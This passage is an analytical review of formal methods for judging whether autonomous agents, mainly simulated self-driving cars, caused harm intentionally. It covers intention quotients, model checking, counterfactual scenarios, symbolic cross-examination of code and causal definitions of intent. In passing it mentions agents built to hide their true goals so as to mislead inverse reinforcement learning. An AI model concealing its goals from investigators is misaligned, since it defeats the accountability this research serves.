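An investigator turns the two numbers into a verdict by setting a minimum for agency and a lower and an upper threshold for the quotient. If agency reaches its minimum, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient at or below the lower threshold is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In every other case the verdict is "not enough evidence".

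In their crosswalk case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the minimum agency at 0.5 and the lower and upper thresholds for the quotient at 0.25 and 0.75. The thesis describes these values as reasonable but arbitrary. When applied to s1 and s2, they give evidence of intentional behaviour for A, evidence of non-intentional behaviour for B and D, and not enough evidence for C. If the modeller divides the approach into forty steps, C's quotient drops to the lower threshold and C gets the same verdict as D, although C accelerates at every pedestrian it meets. If the minimum agency were 0.6, counting the collision state would change A's verdict to "not enough evidence".

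A finding of "not enough evidence" can arise in two ways. When agency is low, the driver had too little influence for its choices to reveal much, so it makes sense to look at other scenarios. In C's case, agency is high, and the score is in the middle because C's behaviour is mixed. The investigator already knows C's whole policy, so there is nothing left to find out about what C does in this model.

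Cano Córdoba suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would require a higher threshold than a civil one. The analogy is loose, because "beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure a court must be that something is true, while the quotient compares a policy with other policies. Nobody has shown how often agents with a quotient of 0.75 aimed at the event, so a court couldn't treat 0.5 as the point where intent becomes more likely than not. Cano Córdoba would ideally have all the parties agree on the thresholds beforehand, which would at least stop anyone from choosing them after seeing the scores.

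The verdict of non-intentional behaviour also indicates that the policy favours avoiding the event. Cano Córdoba shows that an investigator can measure how strongly it does so. The probability of avoiding a collision is 1 minus the probability of having one, so the policy that maximises one minimises the other. Agency therefore stays the same, and the quotient for avoiding a collision is 1 minus the quotient for colliding. B's quotient is 0.04 for colliding, so it is 0.96 for avoiding a collision.

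With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, every agent that shows evidence of not intending the collision also shows evidence of intending to avoid it. That can't be right for all of them, since a car that brakes in s2 only for a red light beyond the crossing gets the same score as one that brakes for the pedestrian.

### Commitment

An average ignores the order of events. Two agents can have the same quotient over a trace even if one favoured the collision less as the trace went on and the other favoured it more. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the quotient could serve as a measure of commitment, though they did not model how an agent reconsiders its intentions over time. The thesis adds a definition that takes the order into account.

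Roughly, an agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the trace onward, its quotient stays high for as long as the event remains open. Cano Córdoba counts the event as open while P_max is above a small threshold and P_min is below 1 minus that threshold. A committed agent may therefore give up once the event is almost impossible, or turn to something else once it is almost certain. This definition follows Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment, except that it uses probabilities from the model instead of the agent's beliefs.

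With a threshold of 0.05 and a required quotient of 0.75, A is committed to the collision from s1 and C from s2. Dividing the approach into forty steps doesn't change the result for C, because only the steps after some point have to meet the requirement. For an agent like C, this test is more informative than the average.

Taken literally, though, the definition allows the chosen point to be the last state of the trace, which in a crash is the collision. The event is no longer open there, so the agent has no requirement left to meet, and every driver counts as committed, including D. The investigator can fix this by requiring that the event still be open at the chosen point. B and D then correctly fail the definition.

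Commitment and the average can also give different results for an agent that changes course late. The thesis illustrates its measures with an agent that stays close to P_max through most of a trace and drops towards P_min in the final state. Cano Córdoba considers this too little and too late to exonerate the agent. But if the event is still undecided in that state, the agent isn't committed under his definition. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires deciding whether a last-second attempt to brake should count in the car's favour.

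### How software finds the extreme probabilities

An investigator can compare four policies by hand, but two actions in each of twenty states already give more than a million policies, so the investigator needs a probabilistic model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one such program, describes three steps. First, the software generates the states and transitions from the user's compact description of the model. It then simplifies the model and solves a set of equations. Finally, it can report extra information, such as the policy that achieves the best result.

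*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the equations for P_max. A target state has a value of 1, and a state from which the target can't be reached has a value of 0. For any other state, the software averages the values of the possible next states for each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the highest average.

A common way to solve these equations is *value iteration*. It starts with 1 for the collision and 0 for everything else, then applies the rule repeatedly. In the first round, s2 gets the larger of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.9, while s1 stays at 0 because s2 was still at 0 when the round began. In the second round, s1 gets the larger of 0.8 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.9, which is 0.72. Nothing changes after that. Keeping the lowest average instead gives the P_min values, 0.1 for s2 and 0.02 for s1. P_agent requires no maximum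 or minimum, because a fixed policy leaves one action in each state and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process driven by chance alone.

The crossing needs only two rounds because the car never returns to an earlier state. In models with loops, the values may keep rising without ever reaching their limit, so the software has to stop before they do. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), until about a decade earlier the popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop, and their results were only lower bounds.

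Stopping the calculation early can make the evidence against the machine look too strong. If P_max is too low, agency is too small and the quotient too high. If P_min is too low, the quotient is also too high for any policy short of the maximum, because the error adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of a fraction smaller than 1. If P_agent is too low, the error lowers the quotient instead. Interval iteration avoids the problem by running a second calculation that starts high and works down, so that the true value lies between the two results. An inquiry that might end in court should use a method that gives such bounds.

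Linear programming, a general optimisation technique, gives exact answers in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. However, *Learning Algorithms* notes that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. Value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, yet it often outperforms general-purpose linear-programming software on common test problems, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that most tools use value iteration because it is fast and can handle large models.

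Cano Córdoba's traffic model has about 120,000 states, and each calculation generally took less than a second on an ordinary computer. The pedestrian in the model can stand on any of 976 grid points, so adding a second pedestrian could multiply the number of states by nearly a thousand. Every extra road user has a similar effect, so larger models could be slow to compute even though the running time is polynomial in the number of states.

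*Statistical model checking* is a less precise alternative that needs less computation. It runs many simulations and counts how often the event occurs. A thousand simulated approaches by driver D would produce about 20 collisions, give or take four or five. That may be precise enough for P_agent, but simulating one policy doesn't show how often the best and worst policies would have collided.

### Choosing the policies for comparison

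P_max and P_min depend on which policies the investigator includes in the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out policies that no real car would follow. In the case study, they exclude those that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise, they would be comparing every moving car with one that never moves.

At the crossing, changing the set of reference policies can change the result completely. A dash marks a driver outside the set.

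| Reference policies | Average agency over s1 and s2 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.75 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 |
| A and B (fast approach only) | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| B, C and D (A left out) | 0.48 | – | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| B and D (braking only) | 0.03 | – | 1 | – | 0 |

B's quotient is 0.04 when all four drivers are compared and 1 when B is compared with D alone. It reaches 1 because B is the more dangerous of the two drivers who brake, and the quotient measures only a driver's position in the range. The average agency of 0.03 is too low for a verdict, because the choice between B and D makes so little difference to the outcome. Whether B was careless in arriving so fast is a separate question. C's quotient rises from 0.64 to 1 when A is removed from the comparison, but average agency drops below 0.5, so the verdict is still "not enough evidence", though for a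 different reason.

Both sides in a dispute would have an interest in which alternatives are included. B's manufacturer could argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody approaches that crossing slowly, which would remove C and D and reduce B's quotient to 0. The calculation can't determine which alternatives are realistic, so investigators should publish the set they used and show how the result changes under other plausible sets.

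The thesis also requires the set to include the agent's own policy, a condition that the 2023 paper does not state. Without it, the quotient can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the set contained only A and B, D's quotient in s1 would be about −0.09, because D is safer than both. The condition also means that investigators can't compare a suspected machine with careful drivers only, because if the machine did aim at the collision, the set has to include a policy that does so.

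### What the investigator needs, and what is missing

The method needs a model that captures everything relevant to the event. Cano Córdoba concedes that such models are often unavailable, but hopes that realistic driving simulators and "digital twins", detailed virtual copies of physical systems, will provide them. The model also has to treat everybody except the car as part of the environment, so the pedestrian makes no decisions and moves according to given probabilities. Cano Córdoba considers this reasonable for judging a single agent, because if the probabilities are accurate, it makes no difference to that agent whether the pedestrian moves by plan or by chance.

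The other requirement is the agent's policy. If the driving software is a neural network, the analyst has to find out which action it picks in each relevant state. When the agent is a language model, one option is to ask it. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes each state to the model in words, translates its reply into an action, repeats this for every state its choices can reach, and then uses Storm to check the result. The technique has worked on small grid worlds, with the model's randomness fixed so that it always gives the same answer. It yields P_agent, but computing the two extremes also requires the parts of the MDP that the agent's choices never reach.

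Investigators who have only recordings of an agent's behaviour could try to reconstruct its policy. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that best explains the recordings, and imitation learning trains a copy of the agent. Cano Córdoba mentions both as possible first steps for his method, provided the reconstruction is accurate enough. Investigators would most want an accurate reconstruction when an agent hides its true goals. Cano Córdoba notes that researchers have built such agents, and that they could mislead inverse reinforcement learning.

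The definitions also cover policies that involve memory or chance. A driver who tosses a coin in s2 has a 0.5 chance of a collision there and a quotient of 0.5. If investigators don't know the odds on the coin, they have to observe enough tosses to estimate them. The computation needed for P_agent grows in proportion to the number of memory states, so a car that remembers whether the last pedestrian made it wait needs twice as much. The extremes are no harder to compute, because when the reference policies are unrestricted, some simple, memoryless policy always achieves each of them.

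Even with a perfect model and the complete policy, the investigator doesn't learn what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose vision system confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. It accelerates to 80 km/h in 30 km/h zones, so the method would find evidence that it speeds intentionally. Inspecting its internals might show that it was trying to keep to the limit.

He defends the result by arguing that the flaw is systematic and, for other road users, equivalent to deliberate speeding. This is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a less convincing one for calling the speeding intentional, because Ashton requires foresight to be judged from the agent's own view of the world, and this car's view was wrong. The equivalence also doesn't help engineers decide whether to repair the sign reader or the objective. Driver A's quotient of 1 has the same limitation, since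 the car would still score 1 if its cameras had never detected the pedestrian.

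## Adding counterfactual scenarios when one trace proves too little

Driver B's quotient of 0.04 comes from a dry road. If B instead arrives on the icy day, braking in s2 lowers the chance of a collision only from 0.90 to 0.89. Almost all the risk now comes from the fast approach, so B's quotient over s1 and s2 rises to 0.97, although its policy is the same. Average agency is only 0.28, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". That is probably the right verdict, but the investigator still needs to explain the crash.

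One way to get more evidence is to find out what the same driver would do in similar situations. Cano Córdoba and colleagues ask what an agent could have done differently and how it would have behaved in other circumstances. Agency and the quotient address the first question. To address the second, the researchers add *counterfactual scenarios*, which are cases close to the real one with some facts changed.

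### How the loop works

The investigator starts with the real trace and stops if it is enough for a verdict. Otherwise, software generates a batch of counterfactual traces, computes agency and the quotient for each, and averages these values with those from the real trace. If the averages are still not enough for a verdict, the software adds another batch, and repeats this until there is a verdict or the number of traces reaches the investigator's limit.

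The table shows the results for the four drivers when the real trace is the icy crash and the added traces are the same crash on a dry road.

| Traces in the average | Average agency | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy crash alone | 0.28 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Icy crash and one dry | 0.51 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Icy crash and four dry | 0.66 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0 |

One dry-road trace is enough for a verdict on A (evidence of intentional behaviour) and on D (evidence of non-intentional behaviour). B needs four before its quotient falls below 0.25. C never gets a verdict, because its average moves towards its dry-road value of 0.64, which lies between the thresholds.

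These figures weight every trace equally, which is the natural reading of "average". But Cano Córdoba also writes of aggregating the results from all the states in the traces, which could mean weighting them by agency, as he does within a single trace. B would then need only two dry traces, because the icy one would have less weight. An investigator should choose between these weightings before starting, since the choice can change when the loop stops.

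### Where the scenarios come from

Experts can supply the scenarios by asking counterfactual questions, as accident inquiries already do. For a car that has hit a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the car had driven slower, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or if the road had been in a different condition. The expert then has to turn each question into a trace in the model, which is a lot of work.

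Software can take over much of this work if the model describes each state with separate variables, such as the car's speed and the slipperiness of the road. The expert decides which variables may change and by how much, and the software samples traces within those ranges. In the 2023 paper, the "integral" variables change, including the positions of the car and the pedestrian, while "peripheral" variables, such as the positions of people behind the car, stay fixed.

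Cano Córdoba's thesis reverses this by keeping the integral variables exactly as they were in the crash and changing the peripheral ones, which describe the surroundings, such as the size of a puddle. The reversal is substantive because the 2023 formula gives each changed variable a single value for the whole trace, which works for the size of a puddle but not for the position of a moving car.

In the thesis's version, the car and the pedestrian make the same movements in a slightly different world. The trace has to end in the event and be possible in the model, meaning that some action could lead from each state to the next, even if the agent would not choose that action. The agent's own choices affect the result only through P_agent.

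The remaining method needs a measure of distance between states. A counterfactual trace then has as many states as the real one, each within a set distance of its counterpart. A modeller with no suitable measure can use *bisimulation distances*, which are defined for any MDP and treat two states as close if the same actions have similar consequences in both. Cano Córdoba warns that they take a lot of computation and make it harder to explain why two states are close. In court, the second problem would probably matter more than the first, because "the same crash without the ice" is easier to defend than "a crash at distance 0.3".

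### The crosswalk study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the loop on a simulated road 60 metres long, with a crosswalk, a slippery stretch and a parked truck that blocks the car's view. A pedestrian crosses and the car hits them. The car's top speed is 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and at each step it can accelerate, brake or coast. Accelerating and braking change its speed by 1 or 2 metres per second on the dry road, but may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian moves a metre at a time or stands still, and tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

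The agent under investigation heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can. Cano Córdoba explains that both the agent and the crash were made by hand for the experiment, so the "real" trace does not come from an actual accident. The study tests whether the method finds an intention that the agent's designers put there.

On the original trace, the agent's quotient was 0.73, just below the upper threshold of 0.75, and its average agency was 0.18, far below the minimum of 0.5.

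The software then changed the surroundings. It moved the start of the slippery stretch from 20 metres to anywhere between 10 and 30, and its end from 45 metres to anywhere between 35 and 55. It changed the slipperiness from 2.5 to between 1 and 4, where 1 means not slippery at all. The truck could be there or not. The pedestrian's "hesitancy factor", originally 0.5, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. (The name is confusing, because a pedestrian with a factor of 0 never steps into danger and one with a factor of 1 ignores the car completely.)

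The software added traces in batches of five. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages over five runs.

| Traces | Quotient | Agency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | – |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude that there is evidence that the agent hit the pedestrian intentionally. The quotient passed 0.75 with the first five added traces, and the other fifteen raised agency to its minimum. Agency barely reached that minimum, so a slightly higher one would have kept the loop running.

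Two other agents also went through the same crash. One drives as fast as possible and ignores the pedestrian, and the other drives cautiously. After 26 traces, the cautious agent had an agency of 0.50 and a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The fast agent still had no verdict at the limit of 100 traces, with an agency of 0.64 and a quotient of 0.53. In this comparison, the agent built to hit the pedestrian had an agency of 0.52 and a quotient of 0.86 after 21 traces.

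Like driver C, the fast agent has agency well above the minimum and a quotient that has settled between the thresholds, so more scenarios of the same kind are unlikely to help.

The three scores come out in the order the designers intended. This is encouraging, but three agents built to behave differently are an easy test, and the result doesn't show how often the method would be wrong about agents whose aims nobody knew beforehand. Cano Córdoba says a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of what different agents intend.

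In cases like this one, a single well-chosen scenario may be more persuasive than the averages. The three agents' collision probabilities are too close on the original trace to tell the agents apart with any confidence, but they differ clearly on a counterfactual trace with high agency. Such traces generally have a short, mild slippery stretch and no truck, so the pedestrian is visible and the brakes work.

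### An "or" in the definition of a collision

The formula for a collision in this study looks wrong. As printed, the car has hit the pedestrian if they are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* within 5 metres across it. It would then count as a collision if a car waited 10 metres back while the pedestrian crossed in front of it, or if a car drove past someone on the far pavement.

The 2023 paper and the 2025 thesis both print "or" in the formula. With "and" instead, the formula describes a square around the car, which makes sense, though it still counts a near miss as a collision.

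The results suggest that the software used "and". If nearly every encounter counted as a collision, even the safest policy could seldom avoid one, so agency would usually be close to 0, and an average of 0.64 over a hundred traces would be very hard to explain. The paper's code should show which definition was used, and it is worth checking before relying on the figures, because every probability in the study depends on that definition.

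### What the added scenarios can prove

Each counterfactual trace has to end in a collision. This requirement doesn't automatically condemn a careful driver, because D's quotient is 0 even on a trace where it hits someone. But it excludes scenarios in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement, which could be very informative. Cano Córdoba observes that a driver who wants to hit the pedestrian would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, while a reckless driver wouldn't care where the pedestrian was. An investigator would therefore want to see how both drivers pass someone who never steps into the road.

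(The distance-based definition, as printed, only requires the real trace to end in the event. This is probably another misprint, since the definition based on state variables clearly requires it of the counterfactual trace.)

The analyst also chooses the ranges. If the analyst of B's icy crash had allowed only icy roads, B's quotient would have stayed at 0.97 and its agency at 0.28, however many traces the software added. With dry roads included, the added traces eventually give evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Neither range is obviously wrong, since dry roads show what B does when braking works and icy roads show that it goes fast even when braking won't help. Investigators could make manipulation harder by publishing the ranges before they see any scores.

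Analysts also choose which traces to sample from within the ranges. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow them to favour traces with high agency, but describe the sampling in the crosswalk study as uniform. The published figures don't fit uniform sampling well. Agency depends on the surroundings and the reference policies, not on the agent under investigation, so under uniform sampling all three agents should have met scenarios with about the same average agency. For the fast agent, the 99 added traces averaged about 0.64. Five traces like that would have raised the first agent's average from 0.18 to about 0.57 and ended its loop immediately. Instead, its average reached only 0.33 after five traces and took twenty to reach 0.50.

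The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because the first figure varied little over the five runs (standard deviation 0.02). Sampling that increasingly favoured high-agency traces would produce it, but some other detail of the software might too. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains the pattern.

Favouring scenarios with high agency doesn't necessarily push the quotient towards intent, and the cautious agent still scored 0.14. But it weakens the minimum agency as a safeguard, because an analyst can usually reach the minimum by adding more scenarios in which the agent has greater influence. Adding them doesn't change the agent's influence over the actual crash, which stays at 0.18.

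The loop also checks for a verdict after every batch and stops as soon as it finds one. An agent whose average drifts around 0.75 could cross the threshold at any of these checks, so a high limit on the number of traces makes a verdict by chance more likely. The first agent's quotient kept rising after it crossed 0.75, so this probably didn't affect its verdict. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance would reduce the risk, as would running more after the threshold is crossed to see whether the result holds.

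Even if the sampling is sound, the verdict may be about the agent's general disposition and not about this crash. For example, a car might steer at pedestrians whenever it can see them. If a truck hides a pedestrian until the car is two metres away, and the car slides into them on ice, the crash is an accident, because the car could not have aimed at someone it hadn't detected. But the loop would still report evidence of intent if it used scenarios with a clear view, because those show what the car usually does.

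Ashton requires temporal consistency, meaning that the intention existed when the agent acted. This is hard to show with evidence from other scenarios. Cano Córdoba intends the method for understanding one sequence of events, but once twenty counterfactual traces are added, the crash itself is only one of the 21 traces in the average.

Averaging scores across scenarios has a reasonable defence when the agent is a fixed policy. People sometimes act out of character, which is one reason to be wary of judging a particular act by a person's general habits. A fixed policy always picks the same action in the same state, so what it does on a dry road is reliable evidence about its behaviour there, and some evidence about what training taught it to favour. But the icy road is a different state, and the policy may treat it differently. The policy's general disposition may be all that matters to an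 engineer deciding whether to withdraw the car, but a court deciding about one collision should see the score for the crash separately from the average.

### Questioning the program itself

An investigator with access to the software can also look for answers in the code. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) describe a way to do this that resembles cross-examining a witness. They call the procedure CLEAR (counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement) and the tool that carries it out soid. Several of them also worked on the crosswalk study.

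The procedure begins with the car's logs. The investigator picks a critical moment and describes it as a list of values, such as the other car's position and its turn signal. Changing a value gives a counterfactual. Replacing it with a range gives a whole family of them, from which the tool removes the real case. The investigator then names a behaviour, such as moving into the junction, and asks one of three kinds of question:

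- A *factual* query asks whether the car did it.
- A *might* query asks whether there is any case in the family in which the car would do it.
- A *would* query asks whether the car would do it in every case in the family.

To answer, soid uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with symbols in place of some of its input values. For example, a program might make a car accelerate if the nearest pedestrian is more than 20 metres away and brake otherwise. An ordinary test might set the distance to 25 metres, and the car would accelerate. Symbolic execution represents the distance as *d* and follows both branches, recording that the car accelerates if *d* is above 20 and brakes otherwise. The result is a logical formula that describes what the program does on every path it can take.

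An *SMT solver* (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that can handle arithmetic as well as pure logic, then checks the formula against the question. If the question is whether the car would brake at every distance from 10 to 30 metres, the answer is no, and the solver returns a counterexample, such as 25 metres. The investigator can use this example to choose the next question, and decides when to stop and what to conclude.

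The method needs no probabilities for how the road or other people will behave. It leaves the history up to the critical moment unchanged, then freezes the inputs from outside the car while the program makes its decision. The answers show what the car would decide to do, not whether a collision would follow. Scenarios therefore don't have to end in a crash, so an investigator can ask about a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement.

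### Three cars at a junction

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. In the simulation, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way because it has seen another car signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight, and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car by reinforcement learning, using the same program but different rewards.

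The *standard* car gets a large penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. The *impatient* car gets a reward only for speed. The *pathological* car gets a large reward for crashing and a small one for speed, and might suit someone who stages collisions for insurance money. All three moved into the junction in the crash under investigation. The same explanation could fit both the standard and pathological cars, namely that moving straight ahead probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

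The researchers proposed two questions to distinguish the standard, impatient and pathological cars. Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was? If the car had arrived first and the other car hadn't been signalling, would it have waited, perhaps to lure the other car out in front of it? They expected the answers to be yes then no for the standard car, no to both for the impatient car, and no then yes for the pathological car.

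The published results include the first question and a broader version of the second, which allows any signal and a range of positions for the other car.

| Car | Could another signal have kept it waiting? | Could another signal or position have kept it waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | yes |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes |

The answers to the two questions are enough to distinguish the cars. The impatient car always goes. The standard car responds to the signal, while the pathological car ignores it but waits in some positions. This behavior is consistent with luring other cars out but doesn't prove it, because the answer to the broader question doesn't establish that the car waits when it has arrived first. To find out, an investigator could narrow the range of positions or look at the example the solver returned.

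Questions about the signal took about 8 seconds. Allowing a range of positions raised this to between about 140 and 280 seconds, because the program could then follow 19 different paths instead of 3. Adding an irrelevant third car roughly doubled the time for the signal questions without adding any paths. The questions that allowed a range of positions took about as long as the crosswalk loop needed for its twenty sampled scenarios, though on different machines. They covered every position the program could represent within the range.

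### A bug outside the model

Judson and colleagues also investigated a program that classifies people's health risk with a decision tree, a learned series of yes-or-no tests. The tree was correct, but the program around it treated measurements in pounds and inches as if they were in kilograms and metres. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, it would calculate a body mass index of 0.05 instead of about 36, and could easily classify the person as low risk.

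The researchers asked whether any weight would have produced a high-risk result, with everything else unchanged. The tool found one in about four seconds. At a height of 70 inches, the program would need a weight of 147,000 to calculate an index of 30, so an investigator who sees the weight in the solver's example may well suspect the units. Someone who examined only the decision tree would find nothing wrong with it. Counterfactual queries like this one can help a harm inquiry distinguish a mistake in the surrounding software from something the model learned to do.

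### Limits of the method

Judson and colleagues argue that a program makes a better witness than a person in one respect, because it can't lie. This is true only if the investigator has the program that was running at the time and an accurate log of what it received. A manufacturer could hand over a different version, and the solver's answers would then be correct for that version rather than for the one that was driving the car. The researchers suggest tamper-resistant logging as a partial safeguard.

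The tool also assumes a deterministic program and does not yet support deep neural networks, which many modern agents rely on. Judson and colleagues hope to add this support using existing software for verifying such networks. Investigators of language-model agents usually have to vary the prompt and observe the response instead.

The answers are also all-or-nothing, so they don't show how common a behaviour is. A "would" query fails if the car behaves differently in even one case out of millions, and a "might" query succeeds if the car shows the behaviour in just one.

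At the crossing, an investigator could tell all four drivers apart by asking whether the car goes fast in s1 and whether it accelerates in s2. They would still need a model of the road to find that C's policy leads to more than twice as many collisions as B's, 0.18 against 0.08 on a dry road. An investigator with both the car's code and the model could use the code to establish what the car would decide and the model to work out how much difference the decision makes.

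## Telling an aim from a foreseen side effect

Suppose two cars both follow driver A's policy, driving fast, accelerating in s2 and hitting the pedestrian on 72 per cent of approaches. The hostile car aims to hit the pedestrian, while the hurried car aims only to arrive on time, whether or not it hits anyone. Both have an intention quotient of 1 at the crossing because their policies are the same, and averaging over more scenarios can't distinguish them as long as they keep acting alike.

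The model can describe the difference only if it includes punctuality. Assume that a car arrives on time only if it never slows down, and that a collision doesn't delay it. The second assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the hurried car indifferent to collisions. Policy A is then always on time. Policy B is on time only on the 20 per cent of approaches where the road is clear, because it brakes on the rest. C and D approach slowly and are always late. The table shows each policy's average score if the hostile car gets one point for a collision and the hurried car gets one point for arriving on time.

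| Policy | Hostile car | Hurried car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 1 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 |

Policy A is best for both cars. Even if every collision made the car late, the hurried car would still prefer A, because A would give it a 28 per cent chance of arriving on time, against 20 per cent for B. The cars differ in how they would drive if they were certain to get what they wanted anyway.

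### Intending to affect something and intending to bring it about

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turn this idea into a definition. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the agent's action. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and has a utility function that scores every possible outcome.

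An agent intends an action if it takes that action when others are available and expects none of them to be better. Someone having an epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because they have no alternative.

Intent is harder to define for outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish between *intending to affect* a variable, such as whether a patient lives, and *intending to bring about* one of its values. They draw this distinction because an agent may not intend an outcome even if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In one of their two examples, a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to cure cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon would not have operated if surgery made no difference to whether the patient lived, but he didn't intend the death.

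In the other case, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. If each death is worth 50 units of utility to Louis, he would plant the bomb even if it couldn't affect Rufus, because it would still kill Sibella. He would also plant it if it couldn't affect Sibella. The first attempt therefore implies that he intends neither death.

The solution is to consider the two deaths together. The test is whether some other action would be at least as good if a set of variables already had the values that the agent's action would produce. The agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a set that passes this test but would fail if anything were removed. If both deaths are certain anyway, Louis has no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect both. If he cared only about Rufus, treating Rufus's death as certain would be enough, and Sibella's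 death would be a side effect.

For an agent to intend to *bring about* an outcome, the outcome must also be possible given the action, and no other possible outcome may have a higher expected utility. The surgeon therefore intends the patient to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" sounds wrong when success is unlikely. We would normally say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win, and that a doctor whose operation works 30 per cent of the time "hopes" to cure the patient.

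The result also depends on which alternatives the chosen action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the reference set. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at one unit, and either programme costs him one unit in overhead. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 to him. If the five schools were certain to get support anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch. When the alternative is the second programme, the test therefore implies that he intends to help only the schools. When the alternative is doing nothing, it gives the more sensible answer that he intends to help both the schools and the clinics.

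Whether a harm counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables in the model. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and the man dying, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate when the person can't imagine the man surviving the hit. A car that stages collisions for insurance money raises the same difficulty, because it needs an impact but gains nothing from an injury.

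### From one outcome to many outcomes and settings

Ward and colleagues express this approach in *structural causal influence models*, which are causal graphs with separate kinds of variable for chance events, the agent's decision and its utility. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. It has only one decision, but that can be the choice of a whole policy, which is enough for the crossing. They build their definition in three steps.

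In the simplest version, which covers a single outcome, an agent intends to cause that outcome if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good as the one the agent chose. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

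Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and the patient dies. Operating is better than withholding surgery even when death without surgery is guaranteed, because it offers some chance of survival. The robot therefore didn't intend the death. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended the survival, because it would have no reason to operate on someone who was going to survive anyway.

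The next version of the definition allows for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. As with Louis, the intended outcomes are a set that together explain the choice, and none can be removed without losing the explanation. Here the set contains the three benefits but not being on the mailing list.

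The final version of the definition accounts for luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. If a signal gets lost and a submarine happens to choose the minefield anyway, the spy has not intentionally caused this, because it would have happened whatever he sent. The definition therefore fixes an outcome only in certain *settings*, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out, and it leaves out any setting that isn't needed.

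In full, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome and the setting belong to sets Y and W for which some reference policy π′ satisfies:

Expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcomes Y fixed, in the settings W, as π would have produced them

Neither set may contain anything unnecessary. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed.

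Ward and colleagues use the example of a content recommender to show a problem with the earlier definition. The user likes either comedy or drama, and the recommender can tell which. The user watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so both kinds of content score equally well. If it shows addictive content, it intends the user to watch, because any other policy would score just as well if the user were going to watch anyway.

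Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest score. The algorithm can't make this happen. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's notion of bringing about an outcome requires that outcome to be the best possible one, so it implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. The notion therefore fails to cover the case that matters, in which the algorithm keeps someone awake watching addictive content.

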